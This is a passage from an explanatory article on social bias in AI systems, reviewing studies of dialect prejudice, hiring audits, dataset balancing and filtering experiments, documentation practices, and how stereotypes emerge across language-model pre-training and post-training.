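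A language model can also respond to race through dialect, without being given a person's name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of these speakers and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. These trials measure an association rather than actual harm, because courts do not sentence people this way.

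The models' open statements about African Americans were much more favourable than these judgements. Hofmann and colleagues also found that post-training with human feedback did not remove the prejudice against the dialect, and could widen the difference between the open statements and the hidden associations. An auditor who only asked a model directly about race would therefore have missed the problem. The prejudice probably comes from the pre-training text, although comparing finished models cannot show when they acquired it. Other researchers have tracked gender bias during training to find out when it appears.

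### Why hiring audits disagree

Recent audits of hiring have had mixed results on whether models favour men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 13 models for a yes or no on matched applications. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Several favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gender gap.

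These effects are small for any one applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 pairs, and the man did better in 1,750 of those. These counts and the 1.9-point gap imply a total of about 48,000 pairs, so the name made no difference in roughly 95% of them. An employer that screened thousands of people with the model would still reject some because of their names.

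*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the scores models gave to résumés with and without names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) asked six models to act as recruiters or job seekers, and varied the wording of the job advertisement.

| Audit | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Rarely favoured women | Usually favoured white names |
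| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Answer yes or no | One model favoured men, several favoured women, two neither | One model favoured white names, others Black names |
| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Score résumés with and without names | Varied by model and résumé | Varied by model and résumé |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Rate interest in a job as an imagined applicant | Negligible difference | Black applicants least interested when the wording was exclusionary |

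The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. A tiny difference in score can change a ranking, and one place may decide whether a résumé makes the shortlist. The same difference would change a yes-or-no answer only if the applicant were close to the borderline. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* found that models can also behave differently when they compare people directly.

Audit results also depend on the prompt and the résumé. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, exclusionary wording in the job advertisement lowered scores by 0.73 points out of 10 even when the prompt did not mention race, and mentioning race added to the effect. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A DeepSeek model raised its score for a human resources résumé only when the name was a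 woman's. Audits that each used only one of these résumés could have reached very different conclusions.

Audit results may depend most on the model and version tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of 13 models to favour white applicants and the only one to favour men, and that the race and gender gaps tended to be correlated across models. The paper suggests that developers' alignment efforts, usually made in post-training, have shifted preferences towards women and minorities at the same time. This would explain why newer models can favour women although their training text describes a labour market that has often favoured men. But the models also differ in their pre-training data, size and design, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of post-training. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be a better test.

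An employer's own instructions, advertisements and shortlisting rules could also change the result. Audits of general-purpose models are therefore only indirect evidence about the commercial hiring software that job applicants have challenged in court.

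## Experiments that change the training data

An auditor who finds a gap in a finished system usually has to infer its cause, but researchers who train their own models can test possible causes. They change one feature of the data, retrain the same network with the same method, and see whether the gap changes. Each experiment also tests a way to mitigate bias at the data stage, because a developer correcting the data would have to make the same kind of change.

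### Sex ratios in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest conditions, such as pneumonia and collapsed lung, on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. The training sets were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each condition, so different base rates could not explain the results. The team repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested every network on men and women separately.

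Networks trained only on X-rays from one sex did worse on the other. The same pattern appeared with three network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split.

In this task, training on equal numbers of men and women did not detectably reduce accuracy for either sex. The resulting network did about as well on women as one trained entirely on women, although it was trained on half as many women's X-rays. Apparently, a network can learn much of what it needs for diagnosing women from men's images, provided the data also includes enough women.

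The two collections were 43.5% and about 40% female. The experiment tested no female share between 25% and 50%, so it does not show whether an ordinary collection is skewed enough to cause harm. It does make representation skew a less likely cause of the missed disease in women in the Boston collection, which was 48% female.

Training on equal numbers of men and women may not prevent bias if disease is much more common in one sex's images. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) varied this imbalance in the training data for classifiers that look for peripheral artery disease in photoacoustic images, which are made with light and sound. The four training sets ranged from one with equal disease rates in both sexes to one in which every patient with the disease was male. Shortcut learning means relying on an easy cue, such as signs of the patient's sex, instead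 of signs of the disease. The test pool had only 40 members, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

### Equal numbers of faces

An even split of the training data helped less in face recognition. For *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues built 89 training sets from a collection with 7,000 people in each of four categories, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Each set had 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and only the mix of categories varied. They then tested the network trained on each set with 6,000 pairs of photographs from each category, measuring how often it correctly judged whether both showed the same person.

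They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance of each accuracy from the mean and is zero when all four are equal. The table shows three of the mixes. Where one category has 30%, the others share the rest equally.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
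| 30% African | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% Caucasian | 71.9% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 11.4 |

When the training data contained equal numbers of faces from each racial group, the network was still nine percentage points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African or Asian ones. Raising the share of African faces to 30% reduced the variance in accuracy between groups and left average accuracy at about 75%. Gwilliam and colleagues concluded that some skewed datasets produce less bias than balanced ones.

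Their figures fluctuate too much to establish that 30% is a better share than 25%. The variance also fell when the extra faces were Caucasian, the category that already had the highest accuracy. Of the 22 mixes closest to the equal one, 21 had a lower variance than it did, which suggests that the equal mix had an unlucky training run. When the team replaced Indian faces with African ones in four small steps, the variance went from 10.5 to 13.3, 10.4, 12.2 and 8.2.

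None of these 23 mixes closed the gap. In every one, accuracy was at least 79% on Caucasian faces and below 74% on African and Asian faces.

One reason may be that the photographs in some categories are less useful for training. In a separate experiment with the ArcFace method, networks trained only on Asian faces got 71.8% of the Asian pairs right, compared with 75.0% for those trained only on African faces and 76.4% for those trained only on Caucasian faces. The Asian and Indian faces also filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs, which could have made them less helpful. The collection was balanced by number of people, but its categories did not help the network equally.

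### How a model amplifies an imbalance

Models can also exaggerate the imbalance in their training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this with imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. For an activity *o* and a group *g*, they defined a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of photographs that show a member of group g doing activity o, and the sum in the denominator counts the photographs of that activity for all groups. In the training data, 66% of the people cooking were women, so the score for cooking and women was 0.66. The team then had the trained model label new photographs with a similar mix of people. It labelled 84% of the people cooking as women, which gives a score of 0.84. Amplification is the second score minus the first, here 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

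To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues took every pair of an activity and a group in which the group was over-represented in the training data, meaning a score above 0.5 when there are two groups. They added up the differences for these pairs and divided by the number of activities. The mean amplification was 5.0 points for the 212 activities in imSitu, and 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up at least 70% of the people. It was 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in COCO, another widely used set of photographs. Cooking was therefore an unusually strong example, as was serving, where men made up 40% of the people in the training photographs and 12% in the model's answers.

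A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 photographs show 66 women and 34 men cooking, and that the person's sex is obvious in half of each group. The model labels those 33 women and 17 men correctly. It labels the other 50 people as women because that is the more probable label, since two thirds of the people cooking in the training data were women. In total, it labels 83 of the 100 as women, close to the measured 84%. The share of unclear photographs is hypothetical, but the mechanism is the same as in the PULSE experiments, where a program that always chose the more probable animal turned most of the cats into dogs.

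This explanation suggests that showing equal numbers of men and women cooking would solve the problem. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this on models that named the objects or activity in a photograph but not the person's sex. They removed photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

Because the models did not name anyone's sex, the team needed an indirect measure. They trained a second network to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from a model's output alone. If the output contains no information about sex, the second network will be right half the time. Even the correct labels can help a network guess sex if, for example, plates appear more often with women. The team therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's output, then measured how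 well a network could guess sex from them. Amplification is how much more accurately a network can guess sex from the model's output than from these altered labels.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Sex guessed correctly from model's output | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
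| Sex guessed correctly from labels with random errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

Balancing made the labels almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on things in the photographs that nobody had labelled. For example, children might appear often in cooking photographs, and more often with women than with men across the dataset. A model that associates children with cooking will predict cooking more often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. Developers cannot balance how often children appear with men and women if the dataset doesn't record which photographs include children.

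Balancing the data helped somewhat. The second network's success on COCO fell by seven points, so the model's output revealed less about sex overall. Balancing also removed almost three quarters of the COCO photographs and made the models less accurate, which complicates the comparison. The study is good evidence that equal label counts are not enough, but a larger balanced dataset might have done more.

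### Filtering that adds a new skew

Developers usually filter violence, sexual content or abuse out of web data before training models on it. OpenAI tested the effect of its filters for DALL-E 2 by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered images and the other on unfiltered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, while the version trained on filtered images produced almost exclusively men.

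OpenAI then counted words in the captions of its training images and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used as filters might be biased. The company had also set the filters to remove any doubtful image. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

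If the two words had been equally common before filtering, these reductions would have lowered the share for "woman" from 50% to about 48%, a small change compared with the near-disappearance of women from the CEO pictures. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the filters removed far more women from some kinds of image than from others, or whether the model amplified a small shift.

OpenAI corrected for the filter's effect by giving the remaining images different weights. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog image twice in the training loss restores the balance. For real images, the company trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered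 set is four times as likely to come from that set as from the filtered one, so it gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its pictures became much closer to those of the unfiltered model. This correction, applied during training, was designed to match the unfiltered dataset, so at best it could restore the unfiltered model's preference for male CEOs.

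OpenAI later changed the filters too. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters gave the next model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women. But they also leave more borderline images in the training data, so the safeguards on the finished product have more to catch.

Text filters can have similar effects. One common method removes any text that contains a word on a list of banned terms, whether the word is used as an insult or neutrally. Google's developers used this method to build C4, a large collection of web text, and in 2021 Dodge and colleagues found that the filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

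Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on samples of English web pages collected in August 2024. They identified people named in the text and looked up their sex and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, and only 21% referred to women. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

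| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, popular web pages as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but not for the quality filters, which keep text that resembles a chosen standard. Those removed a larger share of the mentions of men, and much more text altogether. By these figures, the word list would lower women's share of mentions by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the second quality filter would raise it from 21% to 25%. A developer who uses several filters would have to measure their combined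 effect.

The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, who are unlikely to be representative of everyone mentioned in web text. It also counts mentions without considering what the text says about the person. A filter that removes abuse of women will reduce mentions of women, which may be an improvement. The team did not train models on the filtered text, so the results do not show how filtering affects a model's behaviour.

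### Balancing images and their captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much balancing helps at a larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, which match images to text, on a billion examples each. They distinguished between how often each sex appears in the data and which occupations it appears with. Their algorithm dropped about 10% of the image–text pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and no occupation was tied to either sex.

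The team first tested whether the models had a general preference for "man" or "woman" by asking them which was the better label for each of 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Where a picture contains no evidence of anyone's sex, a model should give both labels the same probability. Training on more of the original data didn't reduce the models' preference, but balancing the data did. The data used last in training had a strong effect. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely countered the preference, and returning to the original data could bring it back.

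Links between sex and occupation changed more slowly, and how much they changed depended on the total time a model spent training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A company can therefore correct a model's general preference for one sex by fine-tuning it on balanced data at the end of training, but this does less to weaken its association of nursing with women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

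They also tried to correct for indirect cues, like the children in the cooking photographs. A model might connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The team asked a language model for a list of such cues, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced those as well. This further reduced the general preference in some models but made the occupation links worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many requirements at once.

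A larger test used two models of a newer type, SigLIP, each trained on 10 billion examples. The team showed each model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The next table gives the largest gap for any occupation. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69% of the time and the other about 31%.

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
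|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing reduced the largest gap by an eighth to just over a quarter. Most of the link remained, consistent with the finding that equalizing label counts leaves much of a stereotype in place. The team concluded that developers should combine balanced data with corrections at later stages.

Balancing had mixed effects on the models' general performance. It removed many pictures of people, which helped the smaller CLIP models classify objects but made them worse at matching photographs with captions. This decline did not appear in the SigLIP test, where the team had also removed pairs whose text did not fit the image. The balanced SigLIP model found a correct caption among its top five choices for 87.1% of COCO photographs, compared with 86.0% for the unbalanced model. Balancing data does not have to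 make a model worse, but a developer who tested only object recognition could miss the harm to tasks involving people.

### Fine-tuning on cleaned text

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on corrected text instead. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested this on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They removed sentences that expressed strong stereotypes. Because the text contained about 592,000 words for men and 235,000 for women, they also rewrote many sentences about men to be about women.

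Studies of this kind often compare the fine-tuned model only with the original. Görge's team also compared it with the same model fine-tuned on similar but uncleaned text. On BBQ, a standard test of biased answers where zero is the best score, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.112 before fine-tuning, 0.077 after fine-tuning on the more carefully rewritten text, and 0.016 after fine-tuning on the uncleaned text. The improvement over the original model therefore can't be credited to the cleaning. Several other apparent improvements also shrank or vanished in this comparison.

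Cleaning had a clear effect on a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". The team used ten occupations that people associate with women and ten with men. The table shows the test scores converted to the share of gendered words that were female.

| Model | Men's jobs: before / uncleaned / cleaned | Women's jobs: before / uncleaned / cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% / 29% / 65% | 78% / 85% / 95% |
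| Llama 3.2 1B | 25% / 19% / 51% | 73% / 72% / 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% / 20% / 47% | 71% / 60% / 74% |

The comparison with uncleaned text shows that the change in the data caused the models to use more female words, whether a job was associated with men or women. The rewriting had added women to the text without adding men. The increase in female words brought the two Llama models close to an even split for jobs associated with men, but it made all three models more stereotyped for jobs associated with women. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection. Someone who averaged the results over all 20 jobs could mistake it for a loss of stereotypes.

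The fine-tuning data was also tiny compared with these models' pre-training data. Cleaner pre-training data might still prevent a stereotype that fine-tuning failed to remove. Testing this requires training models from scratch on different data, as in a comparison of 25 data recipes for language models.

### The cost of collecting better data

Balancing a dataset by removal discards data, as it did with most of the COCO photographs. The alternative is to collect more data from the underrepresented group, which can burden the people who supply it. Google's contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans intended to make a product fairer, and those with little money were in a poor position to refuse.

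Developers who collect photographs from the web avoid the cost of recruiting people, but they usually don't ask the people pictured for permission. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that the person who chose to put a picture online may not be the person in it. Their collection also assigned every face to one of four racial categories, sometimes contrary to the person's own identity. Developers who try to make a system fairer by balancing racial groups need such labels, which can be strangers' guesses.

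Training on someone's photograph can also threaten their privacy. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly. When the company generated pictures for 50,000 captions from the training data, it found a few hundred copies, mostly of simple graphics that appeared many times in the dataset with small variations. The copying stopped after the company removed near-duplicates. This suggests a risk in repeating the few available photographs of a small group to increase the group's influence on the model, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

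Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in 2025, contains about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from around 80 countries. The people pictured consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. The benchmark is for testing whether systems work equally well for different groups and is not a training set, so it can reveal an error gap but doesn't supply the data to close it. The face collection that Gwilliam and colleagues used for training has 28,000 people, about 14 times as many, and commercial developers may use far more.

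Asking for consent may be more practical than it appears from these numbers. Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs to one racial category: five more of each of the 2,500 people already in it, or ten of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people improved accuracy more in all but one comparison. If this holds for larger systems, a developer could improve accuracy considerably by paying existing volunteers for more pictures. The developer would still need enough people to represent the group, and some of them may not want face recognition to work better on them.

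### What documentation can do

Someone who wants to use a dataset needs to know who is in it, how its creators obtained the data and what they removed. In the years after 2018, researchers including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell proposed standard forms for this information. Datasheets describe a dataset, and model cards describe a finished model and its intended uses.

Good records make some problems easy to find. C4's developers released both a filtered and an unfiltered version, so outsiders could compare them to see what the list of banned words had removed. Records can also prevent misuse. A hospital that knows a collection of X-rays is 90% male can look for another one or test the resulting model carefully on women. Hospitals often cannot find this out, because most public medical image collections did not record each patient's sex when Larrazabal and colleagues checked in 2020.

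Documentation of the largest models has become less informative. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 technical reports and found that recent ones often follow the standard forms but describe their filters only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality text but doesn't explain what they removed. The two researchers found no mention of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test of its own filters on these models because they have neither the filters nor the original data.

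Even complete records would miss some causes of bias. The form for a cooking dataset could correctly record that half the people are women but omit the children in the background. The form for the face collection could list 7,000 people in each category, even though the Asian photographs were less useful for training than the others.

Automatic measurements have similar limits. Researchers often check whether image collections differ in content by training a network to tell which collection a picture came from. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found that networks can do this largely from traces of the pictures' original resolution. When they grouped pictures by what the pictures showed, the apparent differences between large web collections almost disappeared. A measured difference between datasets may therefore have little to do with the people or scenes in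 them, and developers can learn how it affects a model only by training and testing one.

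## Tracing bias through the training of language models

Most companies release only the finished version of a language model, so outsiders can't tell whether a stereotype came from the pre-training text or from a later stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its OLMo models with their training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). The research group EleutherAI has done the same for its Pythia models. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same bias test and see when the result changes.

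Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly on CrowS-Pairs. This benchmark has 1,677 pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". For each pair, the team recorded which sentence the checkpoint gave a higher probability, adjusted for length. The score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence had the higher probability, and 50% is supposed to mean no preference.

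### When stereotype scores rise

The table covers OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from its random starting state to its finished version. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training that uses different data.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
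| 6.8% of pre-training | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| End of post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pre-training, with almost nine of those points coming in the first 0.5% of pre-training and 12 in the first 6.8%. It stayed the same through mid-training and post-training, although some categories changed slightly. The pattern was much the same in the larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in a Pythia model with one billion.

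The models were also learning to use English in this early period. OLMo 2 1B's score on a standard test of predicting the last word of a passage rose at nearly the same time as its stereotype score. Yahia and colleagues think the model learns English and stereotypes in the same way, by learning which words tend to occur together. Two quantities that climb early and then level off will be strongly correlated whatever the reason, so the team also looked for the stereotypes in the training text.

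### Measuring associations in the training text

They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear near each other with how often each appears at all:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ c(u, v) × M / (c(u) × c(v)) ]

Here c(u) and c(v) are the number of times each word occurs, c(u, v) is the number of times u occurs within 40 words of v, and M is the number of words in the text. The team added one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero for pairs that never occurred together.

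One sentence in the benchmark describes Italy as full of lazy people, and the paired sentence replaces "lazy" with "diligent". In a hypothetical text of 1,000,000 words, "Italy" occurs 1,000 times, "lazy" 250 times and "diligent" 125 times. "Lazy" occurs near "Italy" 32 times, and "diligent" occurs near it 8 times.

- for "lazy", log₂ (32 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 250)) = log₂ 128 = 7
- for "diligent", log₂ (8 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 125)) = log₂ 64 = 6

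The difference, 7 − 6 = 1, measures how strongly the text favours the stereotype. "Lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also twice as common overall. Its association with "Italy" is therefore only twice as strong, and each doubling adds one on this scale.

Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for each pair of sentences, using samples of each model's training text. They then checked whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in the pairs with the largest differences, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. The untrained models showed no such correlation. By step 2,000, about a thousandth of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, the correlation was statistically significant in both OLMo and Pythia, and in OLMo it persisted through post-training.

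This is good evidence that the models take their stereotypes from associations in the text. But it is only a correlation, and the count does not distinguish sentences that repeat a stereotype from sentences that reject it. A developer who wanted to use this evidence to reduce bias at the data stage would still have to find out how changing the text affects the model.

### The 25 data recipes

The Allen Institute had trained a set of one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pre-training data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 of these data recipes, which used different collections of web text, left out particular sources or applied different quality filters. Every model scored above 50% on both CrowS-Pairs (52.0% to 59.7%) and StereoSet, a similar benchmark (59.4% to 63.7%).

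The table shows four of the changes, with percentage scores before and after each. Dolma, DCLM and Falcon are large collections of text.

| Change to the pre-training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit posts from Dolma | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Keep the best 10% of Falcon and other web text, as ranked by a quality classifier | 56.1% → 59.7% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| Apply the same filter to DCLM | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
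| Keep the most educational 3% of DCLM, as ranked by a different classifier | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one collection and lowered it on another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The effects of mixing collections were also hard to predict, as a blend of 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored higher on StereoSet than either collection did alone.

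Some of this variation is probably chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The highest and lowest CrowS-Pairs scores were 3.9 points apart overall and 19.4 points apart for physical appearance, which has only 72 pairs. They tested only one seed for each recipe, so a change of two or three points could easily come from the seed.

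The seven-point drop with the educational filter is harder to dismiss. All four recipes that applied this classifier to DCLM also scored lower on both benchmarks than DCLM without it, although the differences on StereoSet were small. An educational filter may therefore reduce stereotypes as a side effect. A developer could test this by training several models with different seeds.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, and Biderman and colleagues make the same argument against repairing models afterwards. The checkpoints in Yahia and colleagues' study support the view that the stereotypes come from pre-training. The study's data recipes give much weaker support for removing them there, because most changes to the data had small or inconsistent effects. The recipes were not designed to reduce bias, however, and the study tested no debiasing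 method at any stage. A recipe aimed at the associations in the text might do better, and so might post-training aimed at stereotypes.

### What post-training leaves in place

The score could stay the same even if post-training replaced one source of the preference inside the model with another. To check, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which involves altering a network's internal state at one point and measuring the effect on its output. They added random noise to the numbers representing the word for a group, which made it harder for the model to connect the group with a stereotype. They then restored the original state at one layer and measured how much of the preference came back.

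Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's average preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241, measured as a difference in log-probability. The noise reduced it by 0.096. Restoring the state of the group word at the first layer recovered 70% of that loss. When the team instead used a state copied from the post-trained model, the recovered share changed by about one percentage point. In all three model families they compared, the copied states worked almost exactly as well as the originals.

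The two versions evidently represent these words in nearly the same way. This is less surprising given that post-training did not change the OLMo model much. Its weights before and after post-training typically scored 0.995 on a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction.

The strength of the models' preference for stereotypes did change a little. For professions, it grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen 2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2, although the Llama change could be due to chance.

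### Stories about people whose gender is unstated

A test of written stories gave a very different picture of post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to write short narratives about people in 15 occupations. The checkpoints were the base model and the model after each of three stages of post-training:

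- supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.1 million examples of requests with responses
- preference training, on pairs of better and worse responses
- reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check

The team collected 19,200 stories. In half of them the prompt gave the person's gender, and in the other half the model had to choose it. Another language model then read each story and labelled the person as male, female or unstated. When the prompt had given the gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time.

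When the model had to choose, the odds that it wrote about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If women were half the people the base model wrote about in an occupation, odds 3.14 times as high would raise their share to 76%, while a share of 10% would rise to 26%.

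By the end of training, the model defaulted to women at a higher rate than their share of US workers in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The base model already did this in most occupations. But the ranking of jobs stayed stereotyped. Across the four checkpoints, the odds of a woman were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

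The audits of hiring decisions left open whether post-training made some newer models favour women. Gadhia and colleagues' results fit that explanation, but a base model can only continue a text, so the team gave it the opening of a story to complete and gave the other three checkpoints an instruction. The jump in the odds from 1 to 2.31 could therefore come partly from the different prompt. Across the three post-trained checkpoints, which all received the same prompts, the odds rose by only another 36%, and the margins of error on those figures overlap widely.

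### Can the fine-tuning data explain the shift?

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the supervised fine-tuning data. It contained 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "mother", than male ones (2,412,130 versus 2,239,724), a tiny difference compared with a doubling of the odds. Where the data mentioned the 15 occupations, it mostly associated them with men, which should have pushed the model in the other direction. The team concluded that neither count could explain the change.

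The counts rule out that the model simply copied the overall balance of words, but the fine-tuning data could still have contributed to the bias. The team counted the gender of people in each occupation only in the users' requests, whereas fine-tuning is meant to teach the model to write the responses. The word count covered every kind of task, so a modest number of stories with women as the main character could have influenced the model's storytelling without changing the total much. Retraining the model without those stories would test their effect directly. The team also did not examine the preference data used in the next stage.

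The model wrote about more women, but not in the same way as it wrote about men. When the prompt gave the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had far less effect on the stories about women. By the study's estimates, the finished model's stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men, a difference that counting the women would not reveal.

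### Why sentence pairs and stories can disagree

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed bias, while Gadhia and colleagues found that it changed the assumed gender considerably. They tested different generations of OLMo, but both results could be true of the same model.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs that test whether a model chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse, and 100 that do the same for a carpenter. Before post-training, the model chooses the stereotypical pronoun in 70 of each, for a score of 70%. Post-training then makes it more likely to choose "she" whatever the job, so it chooses "she" for 80 of the nurses and "he" for only 60 of the carpenters. The score is still 70%, although the model now chooses "she" in 120 pairs instead of 100. Such a benchmark measures how strongly the choice of pronoun depends on the job, but it misses a general shift towards women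 because the changes in score cancel out. The stories revealed both the shift and the persistent ranking of occupations.

The two tests also give the model different tasks. Sentence pairs measure the probability a model assigns to text that somebody else wrote, with no instruction attached. Post-training mainly changes how a model responds to requests, so it might alter the stories a user sees while hardly affecting the probability of an isolated sentence. Gadhia and colleagues report that Thaler and colleagues had earlier found something similar in the first OLMo model. Its pre-training text linked gender with occupation, the base model amplified those links, and instruction tuning reduced some of the disparities but did not remove the stereotypes.

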